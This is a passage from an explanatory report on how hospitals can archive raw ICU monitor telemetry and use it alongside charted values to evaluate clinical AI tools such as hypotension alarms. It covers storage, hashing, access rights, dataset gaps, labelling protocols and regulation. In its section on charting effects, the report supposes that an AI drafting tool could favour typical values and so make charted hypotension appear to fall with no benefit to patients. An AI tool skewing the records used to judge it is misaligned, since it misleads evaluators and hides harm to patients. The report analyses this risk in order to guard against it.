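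The choice of data outlet also affects how much detail the archive captures. *Technical challenges related to implementation of a formula one real time data* describes a children's intensive care unit where the central station exported at most about one value a minute, while a separate HL7 link gave one every five seconds. Neither outlet supplied the waveform, so a hospital that wants waveforms has to ask for them specifically.

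An early copy can't undo the monitor's own averaging or correct a badly placed sensor. Some AI tools, such as the Hypotension Prediction Index, run on the monitoring platform itself. If the same arterial line also feeds an ordinary bedside monitor, the hospital can archive that monitor's output instead, although any sensor error will affect both devices.

### Storage that only accepts additions

In append-only storage, software can add a file but cannot overwrite one. Corrections go in as new entries that refer to the old ones. If a technician discovers that a pressure sensor read 7 mmHg too low from 01:00 to 04:00, she adds a note, and the original readings stay unchanged. This protects the archive from both deliberate changes and cleaning programs that overwrite their input.

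A storage lock with a fixed term that administrators cannot lift early is safer than an ordinary version history. *From intensive care monitors to cloud environments* mentions that Amsterdam UMC's cloud service lets users go back to earlier snapshots of the data. That helps after an accident, but version histories usually expire, and an administrator may be able to shorten them.

Append-only storage doesn't stop anyone from adding false data, so only the collection software should have permission to write.

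### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single reading changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. To protect the order of the files too, the archive can include the previous hash in each new calculation:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *file*ᵢ)

A 50-bed unit that saves one file per bed per hour produces 1,200 files a day. Suppose someone changes the invented patient's 58 to 76 in the file for 02:00 to 03:00. When an auditor recalculates the chain, that file's hash and every hash after it will differ from the stored ones. Removing a file from the middle also breaks the chain.

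However, a person who can rewrite the files may also be able to rewrite the list of hashes, so the hospital should send the latest hash each day to someone outside its IT department. With SHA-256, a common method, that hash is a 64-character code, which is enough to check every earlier file.

Hashes reveal tampering but don't reverse it, so the hospital also needs a second copy stored elsewhere. Hashes also can't show that the data were correct or complete when they arrived.

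### Clocks

The devices, the archive and the AI tool should all synchronize their clocks to one shared source, and the archive should store both the device's timestamp and the time the data arrived. Goodwin and colleagues report that every observation in their Toronto archive has timestamps from at least two clocks. If a bedside device's clock is six minutes slow, the error shows up as a gap between the two times.

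Waveform files need extra care because many store only a start time and a sampling rate, and software calculates the time of each reading by counting samples. Goodwin and colleagues cite a wearable sensor that produced 255.69 samples a second, not the 256 its makers advertised. If software used the advertised rate, the last reading in a 24-hour file would appear about 105 seconds too early. Recording a new timestamp every few seconds prevents this.

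CHoRUS, a US project that pools intensive care data from many hospitals, prefers that they submit waveforms with explicit timestamps. It then converts the files to WFDB, a format in which time is inferred by counting samples, so hospitals have good reason to keep their original files.

### Patient links, settings and software versions

Staff sometimes link a monitor to the wrong patient and correct the link later. Suppose they move a monitor from one patient to another at 13:20 but don't change the link until 14:00. For those 40 minutes, an AI tool that relies on the link receives the second patient's readings under the first patient's name.

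The archive should keep the original link, the correction, and the time staff entered each. An evaluator needs the corrected link to establish what happened to each patient, and the original link to reproduce what the tool received. If the correction overwrites the original, an alert at 13:30 may look like the tool's mistake even though the wrong link caused it. The archive will still contain any errors that nobody notices.

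*OMOP Waveform Extension* (Houghtaling, Talapova and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical layout for the index. OMOP is a standard way to arrange health records for research. The layout leaves the raw waveform files outside the research database and stores a reference to each file, along with the patient, the start and end times, and channel details such as sampling rate and gain. Houghtaling and colleagues tried it on data from three sites. A hospital could add each file's hash to the same index.

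The hospital also needs a dated log of firmware versions, averaging times and alarm limits, for the same reason it needs to record the versions of its artefact filters. But the log can't include changes a manufacturer doesn't disclose.

### Who can add, read and delete

Nobody should be able to both alter the archive and benefit from the alteration. One way to divide the rights is:

| Person or system | Add | Read | Delete |
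|---|---|---|---|
| Collection software | Yes | No | No |
| AI tool and its supplier | No | No | No |
| Evaluators | No | Yes, with a log of each access | No |
| Storage administrators | No | Encrypted files only | No |
| Records office | No | No | Yes, with a second person's approval |
| Outside auditor | No | Hashes and access logs | No |

The AI tool still receives its own live feed, but has no connection to the archive. Its supplier should not read the archive either, because a developer who has seen the test data can tune the tool to that data. Stanford applies a similar idea to WAVES, its archive of waveforms from a children's hospital. Approved users normally receive a random 1 per cent of the data, partly so that the rest can serve as a fair test (Miller, Dhillon and colleagues, *WAVES*, 2023).

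Amsterdam UMC assigns roles centrally through its IT department, requires multifactor login, and logs and audits activity. The hospital and the cloud company each hold an encryption key, and data can move between them only when both unlock it. These measures protect well against outsiders, but the published description doesn't mention hashes or locked storage. A central department that assigns every role could also, in principle, give one person too many rights.

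Patients may have a right to withdraw their data, but an append-only archive doesn't allow files to be deleted. One solution is to encrypt each patient's files with a separate key, calculate the hashes from the encrypted files, and destroy the key if the patient withdraws. The files remain and the hashes still match, but nobody can read the contents. A hospital would need to check that its privacy regulator accepts this as deletion.

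A tool can affect what the devices measure even if it can't change the archive. If it prompts a nurse to repeat a cuff pressure, the new reading is real and goes into the archive. The hospital therefore also has to keep a timestamped record of the tool's alerts and prompts, so that an evaluator can tell which readings followed them.

### How much storage does it take?

Five waveforms at 125 samples a second, with two bytes a sample, produce

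5 × 125 × 2 × 86,400 = 108,000,000 bytes, or 108 MB, per bed per day.

For 50 beds in constant use, that is about 2 TB a year before compression. Two archives have published figures for comparison:

| | Per patient-day | 50 full beds for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation above | 108 MB | 2 TB |
| Toronto, compressed | Less than about 40 MB | Less than about 0.7 TB |
| Aachen | About 830 MB | About 15 TB |

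The Toronto figure comes from AtriumDB, the archive of a 42-bed children's unit at The Hospital for Sick Children. *A practical approach to storage and retrieval of high-frequency physiological signals* (2020) reports that a year of the unit's waveforms takes up less than 300 GB after lossless compression, which lets the software restore every sample exactly. The archive gained 720,000 patient-hours in almost four years, or roughly 7,700 patient-days a year, which gives the figure in the table.

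The Aachen figure comes from *Feasibility of a German High-Frequency Neonatal and Pediatric Intensive Care Dataset* (Olivier, Lauterbach Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which reports storing about 3,600 patient-days in 3 TB. The researchers record ECGs at 500 samples a second, but raising one of the five waveforms to that rate would increase the total only from 108 to 173 MB. The rest of the difference probably comes from additional signals, readings taken every second, and the overhead of a general-purpose database. The way a hospital stores the data can therefore affect the archive's size more than the amount of data its monitors produce.

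Either way, the amount is modest. A single modern hard disk can hold 15 TB, so staff, software licences, security and conversion between formats probably cost more than storage.

### What the existing archives contain

An archive can be very large and still lack the signal an evaluator needs. Amsterdam UMC keeps a full copy of its monitor data, including noise and artefacts, from an intensive care unit with 50 beds and 9,716 admissions in two years. The last two columns below are calculated from its published totals for June 2021 to March 2023, when the beds could have supplied about 800,000 hours:

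| Signal | Hours archived | Share of all bed-hours | Admissions with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing, from chest electrodes | 632,813 | 79% | 9,000 |
| Arterial pressure | 343,489 | 43% | 6,700 |
| ECG, lead II | 182,153 | 23% | 7,900 |
| Central venous pressure | 158,930 | 20% | 4,400 |
| Airway pressure | 17,681 | 2% | 190 |
| Pressure inside the skull | 10,908 | 1% | 120 |
| Airway flow | 2,298 | 0.3% | 50 |

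(The description calls arterial pressure the most recorded signal, but its own table has far more hours of breathing.)

Beds are sometimes empty and many patients don't need an arterial line, so these percentages are not failure rates. But a large intensive care unit ventilates far more than 50 patients in almost two years, so most ventilators presumably weren't connected to the archive. The archive could be used to test a blood pressure tool, but it probably has too little ventilator data to test a ventilator tool.

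Stanford's WAVES dataset covers 50,364 hospital encounters between 2008 and 2017. Its total of 10.6 million hours counts each signal separately, so an hour with ECG, breathing and oximeter waveforms counts as three. The dataset has heart rates for 1.6 million hours, which is probably closer to the time patients were monitored. At 125 samples a second and two bytes a sample, all the waveforms would take up less than 10 TB.

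In WAVES, Miller and colleagues have a date of birth for only 40.5 per cent of encounters and the patient's sex for 53.8 per cent. Age is essential for testing an alarm in children, because a resting heart rate of 150 is normal in a newborn but fast in an adult. The published hours for each hospital unit add up to about 133 million, more than 12 times the archive's total, so readers can't use them to tell which wards the archive covers well.

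CHoRUS, part of the US National Institutes of Health's Bridge2AI programme, has the widest reach of these archives. By August 2025 it had data from 14 hospitals and more than 45,000 admissions, according to AIM-AHEAD's *Bridge2AI for Clinical Care Training Program* (2025). It aims to include 100,000 patients by the time its funding ends in 2026. The admission and patient counts aren't directly comparable because one patient can have several admissions.

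CHoRUS tells hospitals to keep waveforms as close as possible to the monitor's raw output and to submit their conversion code with them, so an evaluator can check whether an odd reading came from the monitor or from the conversion. CHoRUS also collects drug doses with the time of each infusion change, which the ventilator dataset from Sabadell, Spain, lacks. Researchers work with the telemetry inside a controlled environment and cannot download it freely.

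Smaller collections continue to appear. In October 2026, PhysioNet, an online repository of medical data, added open waveform recordings from a surgical intensive care unit in Barcelona.

### Who is missing, and why?

Missing hours can bias an evaluation if the lost patients differ from the rest. In Aachen, 117 of 517 admissions (23 per cent) are missing from the dataset. Olivier and colleagues attribute this to data warehouse failures and to missing or faulty links between the monitor data and the patients. Staff made some of the links by hand, and patients with short stays sometimes left before their data had been linked. The archive therefore probably has too few short stays, which include quick recoveries and may include early deaths and transfers.

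Such a gap can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a tool catches 20 of 40 episodes in patients with short stays, for whom it has little history, and 54 of 60 in other patients. Its true sensitivity is 74 per cent. If the archive loses half of the caught and half of the missed short-stay episodes, the tool appears to catch 64 of 80, or 80 per cent.

The gaps in the Sabadell data arise partly because only some beds had the recording system. Clinical staff assigned those beds according to availability and need, and Santos-Pulpón and colleagues included only patients in them. The 13,433 recorded hours are 53.7 per cent of the 25,032 hours that these patients spent on a ventilator in their first eight days. Coverage of all ventilated patients in the unit must have been lower, because the study excluded patients without any waveforms. The public version is also not a raw archive, because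 it replaces readings outside a plausible range with blanks.

Gaps can also affect ordinary readings. SICdb, an Austrian intensive care database, collected monitor values once a minute but averages only 48 per hour for its most common vital signs, according to *Harnessing Big Data in Critical Care*. About a fifth of the minutes are therefore missing a reading.

Some archives have the waveforms but not the patient's history. *MIMIC-III Waveform Database* (Moody, Moody and colleagues, 2020) describes more than three million hours of recordings, but only about a third of the database has linked clinical information. The waveform collection includes 7,870 newborns, but when Olivier and colleagues looked for newborns with both waveforms and clinical information, they found six. Anyone testing a tool for newborns would therefore have outcomes for almost none of them.

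The best defence against gaps is to measure them daily. Each morning, software can compare each bed's occupied hours with its archived hours and record whether a gap came from a disconnected sensor, a network failure or a missing link. The Philadelphia hospital's long interface failures, which nobody noticed at the time, would have shown up the next day. An evaluator can then report how many hours are missing by ward, time since admission and outcome.

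### Why hospitals delete telemetry

Stanford's reason is volume. *Smarter Data Warehousing Preserves a 'Goldmine' of Information* (Malunjkar, 2023) explains that the monitors send their data to a Philips warehouse and only "a tiny portion" reaches the patient's record. According to the paper, the warehouse periodically purges the rest. Stanford now copies the children's data to permanent cloud storage at intervals, which works as long as each copy succeeds before the next purge. Amsterdam UMC deletes its local copy after two years, which leaves much more time to notice a failed transfer.

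Given the storage figures, data volume is less of an obstacle than it sounds, but vendor formats add work and expense. Philips monitors saved the WAVES data in a proprietary format, and the Stanford team needed Philips software to extract them. It is safest for a hospital to keep both the original and converted files, along with the software that reads the originals, because the originals may be unreadable in ten years and the hospital needs them to check the conversion.

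Privacy is a more serious obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, although it allows longer storage for research with suitable safeguards. Patients in Amsterdam can object to their data being used for research, but researchers have to exclude them by hand. In Aachen, the small number of patients makes it hard to guarantee that nobody could recognise a child, so the hospital shares data only under contract.

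Removing identifying details can remove information that an evaluator needs. WAVES moves the start of every encounter to 1 January 2000. This preserves the time of day and the order of events within the encounter, but a researcher can no longer tell whether a child's encounter took place before or after a monitor update. A hospital's own archive should therefore keep the true dates under restricted access, even if the research copy does not.

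Hospitals may also worry about lawsuits, since lawyers can demand stored waveforms that show an untreated episode. Neither the Stanford nor the Amsterdam account mentions this as a reason for deletion, so it is unclear how much this worry matters. The same waveforms could clear staff by showing that an alarm was false. Once a US hospital expects a lawsuit, courts can penalise it for destroying relevant records, so it needs a way to suspend routine deletion.

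Without a raw archive, staff may build their own. Park, Rhim and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the clinical data chaos*, observed nurses at a South Korean trauma centre searching the monitor for notable events, printing the ECG, gluing it to a barcoded sheet and scanning it. The electronic record kept only a summary of the signals. The scans help doctors review a death or an emergency, but they cannot show how often an AI tool missed something, because nurses print only the episodes they notice.

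### Access to raw data under EU law

The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. White & Case's *EU Data Act* says the law expressly includes medical devices. The right covers raw data, pre-processed data and metadata such as device status, but not derived insights such as diagnoses, according to the European Hematology Association's *New EU legislation revolutionizes healthcare data access*. A hospital might therefore have a right to an arterial pressure wave but not to an index that uses the wave to predict low pressure.

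Under the Data Act, the manufacturer usually holds the data, while patients and healthcare providers can count as users (Ropes & Gray's *The Data Act six months to go but what to do*). Users have a right to access the data from 12 September 2025 (SRD Rechtsanwälte's *The impact of the Data Act on the healthcare industry*). They can also pass the data to others, such as research institutions, and sellers must explain before a purchase what data a device generates and where it stores them (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Before the purchase is also a good time for a hospital to ask for waveforms, documented formats and notice of firmware changes.

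Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to design new products with data access in mind. LexBlog's *The EU Data Act's Access by Design Deadline* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can choose indirect access if direct access would be too costly or insecure, or would expose trade secrets, and predicts that this will be the better choice for many medical products. The hospital would then get the data through the manufacturer rather than directly from the device. If the manufacturer also sells the AI tool, the hospital would rely on the seller for the data used to evaluate the tool.

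From 2029, the European Health Data Space will provide another way to obtain health data, through an official approval procedure. These laws help hospitals and researchers obtain data, but they don't require hospitals to keep a raw archive.

### Logging and retention rules

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly, but it mainly covers the tool's own records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log might show that a tool gave a warning at 02:05 but not how the patient's pressure changed afterwards.

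The Act also requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use. That could give them a reason to ask hospitals for telemetry, but the Act doesn't require them to use it. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

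The US FDA uses the term "medical device data system" for products that transfer, store, convert or display device data without controlling the device. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that does only this has generally fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device. A passive archive should therefore avoid most device regulation, but software that also analyses the readings or raises alarms may not. These rules affect what a hospital can build, but they don't set how long it must keep the data.

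US retention rules apply to medical records. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must keep medical records for at least five years, and state laws often set longer periods. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to keep their privacy and security documentation for six years but sets no period for medical records. Whether telemetry counts as part of the medical record depends largely on state law and the hospital's policy. If a hospital includes only validated flowsheet values in the record, it can usually delete the rest of the telemetry.

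Formal trials are an exception. US rules for studies of investigational devices require researchers to keep case histories and supporting data for at least two years after the study ends. That rule would normally cover telemetry used to produce a trial's results, but not the same readings from a tool in everyday use.

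## How should an evaluator use the two records together?

An evaluator should choose one record as the main source of labels before seeing any results, score the tool against both records, and have clinicians review the cases where the records disagree. The evaluator should also check separately whether the tool has changed what staff chart. This procedure is a proposal. Studies have used most of its parts, but no hospital appears to have published an evaluation that uses all of them.

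### Fixing the rules before the results

The audit team writes a protocol before anyone links the tool's output to either record. The protocol specifies the main record, the event definition, the artefact filter, the time window for matching chart entries to monitor episodes, and the score needed to pass. Someone outside the team keeps a dated copy.

Choosing the labels before seeing the scores matters because there are many defensible choices. Four pressure thresholds, three minimum durations, four filters and two records make 96 possible sets of labels. An evaluator who chose among them after seeing the scores could probably find a set that makes the model look good.

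For a tool that predicts low blood pressure, the main record would normally be telemetry, preferably from a separate sensor. The team can still adjust its definition of an event after counting events in an earlier period, as long as nobody has seen how the tool scored.

### What counts as an event?

The definition Kim and Jin used is a workable starting point, partly because it ignores abnormalities already present in the first five minutes of monitoring. But without a minimum duration, it would penalise a tool for failing to predict a single minute at 64, which no nurse would have acted on.

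One way to set the minimum is to ask how long a dip has to last before a warning could help. If a nurse needs about three minutes to reach the bedside and check the line, a one-minute dip is over before she can do anything. Duration alone isn't enough, though, because a very low pressure is dangerous sooner. Here are four episodes under four possible rules:

| Episode | Any minute below 65 | Below 65 for 5 minutes | Below 65 for 5 minutes, or below 50 for 2 | At least 60 mmHg-minutes below 65 |
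|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 for 1 minute | Yes | No | No | No |
| 63 for 20 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 45 for 2 minutes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 58 for 12 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The last rule multiplies the depth below 65 by the time spent there, so 58 for 12 minutes scores 84.)

The third rule seems the most sensible for a warning tool, since it excludes the harmless minute and keeps the short, deep fall. The exact numbers are a clinical judgement and would differ for children or for patients whose usual pressure is high. The team could show clinicians about 50 past episodes and ask which ones they would have wanted a warning about.

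A rule without a minimum counts most patients in the Utrecht surgical data as positive, so it does little to distinguish between them. With no filter, Pasma and colleagues found at least one MAP below 70 in 95 per cent of patients, below 65 in 90 per cent and below 60 in 82 per cent. At the threshold of 65, a tool that alerts on every patient would have a precision of 90 per cent.

Measures that include time were also more closely linked to heart injury. At a threshold of 65, the standardised odds ratio was 1.14 to 1.21 for having any low reading, depending on the filter, and 1.26 to 1.32 for total minutes below 65. This supports a minimum duration only modestly, because the analysis did not adjust for other differences between patients. For example, longer operations allow more minutes of low pressure and may also injure the heart in other ways.

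The protocol also needs a rule for when an episode ends. Suppose a patient's MAP alternates between 64 and 66 every minute for ten minutes. Without an end rule, those ten minutes count as five episodes, and a tool that warned once appears to have missed four. If an episode ends only after five minutes at 65 or above, they count as one. The episode should start at the first low minute, even if the rule requires five low minutes to count an episode. Starting it at the fifth would add four minutes to every warning time.

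Cuff pressures need their own definition of a low-pressure episode. Kim and Jin used cuff pressures and carried each reading forward until the next one. If a cuff inflates every 15 minutes, a single reading of 64 becomes a 15-minute episode, so a five-minute minimum excludes none of these episodes. Requiring two low readings in a row would be safer, but it would miss some real episodes that staff treated after the first reading.

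### Scoring the tool against both records

The team then scores the same alerts twice, once with labels from telemetry and once with labels from the chart. It reports both results and identifies the main one. The results can differ greatly even when the tool hasn't changed, as in the earlier example of 1,000 stays.

The individual mismatches are more informative than the two totals:

| Monitor | Chart | Possible explanations |
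|---|---|---|
| Low | No low value | Nobody charted it, or someone recognised an artefact and left it out |
| Normal | Low | A manual cuff reading, a typing error, a clock error, or the wrong patient |
| No data | Low | The monitor was disconnected, or the archive lost the data |
| Low | Low | A real episode, or a false reading that staff accepted |

The third row is easy to overlook. If a network fault cut off both the archive and the tool, the tool could not have warned anyone, but an evaluation based only on telemetry leaves out those hours. Charted episodes from the gap show at least some of what the tool missed. Two sensitivity figures are worth reporting, one for the hours when the tool was running and one for all hours.

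The team should also repeat the main analysis with other artefact filters, since filters can more than halve the number of very low pressures. Pasma and colleagues advise against using several methods in one paper, because choosing a filter is part of defining the outcome. That is a good reason to have one main filter, but the team can still report the others as a check. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of 65 per cent, and the tool reaches 70 per cent with the main filter, 72 with a second and 61 with a third. Whether the tool meets the requirement then depends on the episodes that only some filters keep, so the clinical reviewers should examine those episodes.

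### Missing telemetry

In Kim and Jin's study, 45.3 per cent of visits to monitored beds lacked at least one vital sign in the monitor data, and a further 21.5 per cent lacked one in the chart. Patients with complete records were more often men, stayed longer and were less likely to go home from the emergency department. A tool's score on the third of visits with complete records may therefore not apply to all patients in those beds.

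It helps the evaluator to break down missing hours by age, sex, race and severity of illness, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in one group. If 5 per cent of hours are missing for 900 adults and 50 per cent for 100 newborns, and all the patients stay equally long, the overall rate is only 9.5 per cent.

An evaluator can also calculate how much the gaps could change the result. Suppose the tool caught 70 of 100 episodes in the available data, and the team estimates from similar patients that another 20 occurred during the gaps. The tool's sensitivity would be 58 per cent if it missed all 20 and 75 per cent if it caught them all. If the hospital would make the same decision at either figure, the gaps don't matter much.

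### Clinicians who review the disagreements

Reviewers need to see the waveform, the chart, laboratory results and drug doses around each episode. They should not see the tool's alerts or scores, notes that mention an alert, or any sign that the tool drafted an entry. Two clinicians judge each case independently, a third settles disagreements, and "cannot tell" is an allowed answer.

The sample should include cases where the two records agree. Researchers who study diagnostic tests have long known that rechecking only the disagreements biases the result, because it misses errors that both records share. Likewise, if reviewers recheck the alerts counted as false but not those counted as correct, the tool's measured precision can rise but not fall.

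The team then has to weight the sample back to the full set. Suppose it finds 440 apparent episodes and reviews 130:

| Found in | Episodes | Reviewed | Judged real | Estimated real episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 300 | 60 | 45 | 225 |
| Chart only | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 100 | 30 | 27 | 90 |
| **Total** | **440** | **130** | **82** | **325** |

Applying the reviewed sample's 63 per cent rate of real cases to all 440 would give 277, which is too low because the sample contains too many of the doubtful chart-only cases. At five minutes a case, two reviewers would need about 22 hours in total, which most hospitals could manage once or twice a year.

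### Testing whether the tool has changed the chart

A tool's effect on charting shows up in capture, the share of monitor-detected episodes that also reach the chart. The test compares capture before and after some units adopt the tool, with similar units that don't adopt it as a comparison. Here is an invented example that starts close to the Stanford figure:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
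| Units that adopted the tool | 26% | 40% | +14 points |
| Comparison units | 25% | 27% | +2 points |
| **Difference** | | | **+12 points** |

Charting improved slightly everywhere, so the rise associated with the tool is 12 points rather than 14.

If the patients were no different after the change, every 100 episodes on the monitor would produce 26 charted episodes before it and 40 after it. A quality measure based on the chart would show 54 per cent more hypotension in the adopting units, and the tool would look harmful even though it had only made the chart more complete.

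The opposite mistake is just as possible. If the tool really cut the number of episodes from 100 to 65, staff would chart 40 per cent of them, or 26, the same number as before, and the tool would seem to have had no effect. If a drafting tool that favoured typical values lowered capture from 26 to 10 per cent, charted hypotension would fall by 62 per cent with no benefit to patients.

The 12-point estimate is valid only if the adopting units would have followed the same trend as the others without the tool. The team can check whether capture moved in parallel in both groups over the previous year or so. A new manager, a charting campaign or a switch to auto-charting in the adopting units could each produce the same result. Choosing at random which units get the tool first protects against these problems better than choosing the keenest ones.

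Monitors also have to detect episodes the same way throughout, with the same averaging time, filter and event definition. This is harder to guarantee with cuffs, because if a tool prompts staff to measure more often, the monitor will detect more episodes and the chart will have more entries. Nurses who work in units both with and without the tool can carry new habits into the comparison group and make the effect look smaller.

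The tool may also change the episodes themselves. If staff treat low pressure sooner, the remaining episodes are shorter, and short episodes are less likely to be charted. Capture could then stay at 26 per cent even if alerts prompted more charting. Comparing episodes of similar length helps somewhat, but the tool may affect which episodes fall into each group.

The sample also has to be large. With 400 episodes in each of the four cells of the table, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 21 points. With 100 in each, it runs from about −6 to 30, so the evaluator could not rule out that the tool had no effect. These intervals assume that episodes are independent, but several often come from the same patient or nurse, so the true uncertainty is greater. With only one or two units on each side of the comparison, adding episodes would not fix this problem.

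If the tool ran silently before launch, the team can find out which episodes account for the rise by splitting those in both periods into episodes with an alert and episodes without. If, for example, capture rises from 27 to 47 per cent for episodes with an alert but stays at 24 per cent for the rest, alerts are the likely cause, and charted labels will overstate the tool's sensitivity. A similar rise in both groups would suggest a broader cause, such as software that drafts entries for every patient.

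Capture is calculated only from episodes on the monitor, so it can't be used to find false chart entries. The team should separately count charted low pressures that have no match in the telemetry, and check whether that number also changes.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

Existing reporting guidelines cover part of this. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, calls for a description of the data sources, the cleaning and quality checks, the outcome definition and the handling of missing data. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early trials of AI tools in live care, covers how input data were acquired and processed, and how missing or poor-quality data were handled. A study could comply with both and still take every label from the chart, as long as it reported doing so, and readers would have to judge whether that choice was sound.

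The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far mostly asked questions about how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency asked which data sources people rely on, such as health records and device logs, and how they deal with poor or incomplete data. It did not ask whether a device could influence the records used to judge it. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the document is neither guidance nor a proposal for new rules.

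The FDA has more detailed expectations for companies that want to sell an AI device, which it sets out in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the draft covers how a company collected, cleaned and annotated its data, what it used as the reference standard, and whether the test data were independent and representative. A company that answered those points fully would have to disclose whether its labels came from a flowsheet or a waveform. The draft has no legal force, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

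In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists ideas from it, including regular retesting, clinicians' review of samples of output, and "shadow deployment", in which a tool runs on live data without affecting care. Another idea is that independent organisations could maintain the test data. The agency also asked how manufacturers, hospitals and others should divide the monitoring. Like the 2025 request, the paper is only for discussion. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* gave 19 October as the deadline for comments.

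The choice of record can affect whether the FDA regulates a tool. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions isn't legally a medical device, but software that analyses a "pattern" of measurements is. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that streaming measurements count as a pattern, while routine vital signs taken at separate moments generally don't. A company might therefore have a reason to build its tool on charted values. Doing so wouldn't exempt a hypotension alarm, because software that supports urgent decisions is regulated anyway, but it could matter for less urgent predictions.

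More evidence on tools in use may come from ECRI, a non-profit that tests medical equipment. On 3 December 2026, it announced an FDA contract to analyse 12 months of data on AI devices in American hospitals, publish the results on dashboards and test some devices in its own laboratory (ECRI, 2026). It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. The announcement does not specify whether the performance data will come from charts, device logs or both, so hospitals that join could still ask for telemetry to be included.

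### If the hospital has no archive

Many hospitals could not run the full procedure. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and pointed to disparities between hospitals, according to 24x7 Magazine.

The best inexpensive substitute is probably to record telemetry for a few weeks before the tool starts and again afterwards. Suppose a unit has three qualifying episodes of low pressure a day. Four weeks would supply 84 episodes, enough to estimate a chart capture rate of 26 per cent to within about nine percentage points. That would be enough to show that most episodes were missing from the chart, but not for the before-and-after test, where four weeks in each cell would leave a margin of about 19 points around the 12-point difference. Twelve weeks in each cell would reduce the margin to about 11 points.

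Short periods of raw telemetry can also be used to correct a longer chart record. Suppose staff charted 26 per cent of real episodes before the tool was introduced and 40 per cent after. Then 520 charted episodes in the first year and 800 in the second both imply about 2,000 real ones. The correction assumes that the weeks with telemetry were typical of their year, but staff may chart more carefully when they know someone is checking.

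Bedside observation takes even less work. In Indianapolis, Rogerson's team made at most one visit a day. The observer read the time from the bedside monitor, which also kept the health record and the stored monitor data synchronized, so clock error was less of a problem. Observation suits ventilator settings and infusion rates better than vital signs, which may have changed by the time a nurse next charts them.

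Observation is also a poor way to find rare events. If patients spend 2 per cent of their time with low blood pressure, the team's 110 observations would include about two such moments. An observer can do better by picking beds at random and comparing the flowsheet with the trends stored on the bedside monitor, which often cover at least the past day. This finds whole episodes, although the trends may be too coarse to show short ones.

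All of the Indianapolis visits took place between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., so they could not show whether charting was worse at night, when fewer staff are usually present. Neither observation nor a short capture would detect later changes, such as a software update that altered which readings the tool drafts. A hospital could limit both problems by repeating the capture after every major update to the tool, the monitors or the EHR and including nights and weekends each time.
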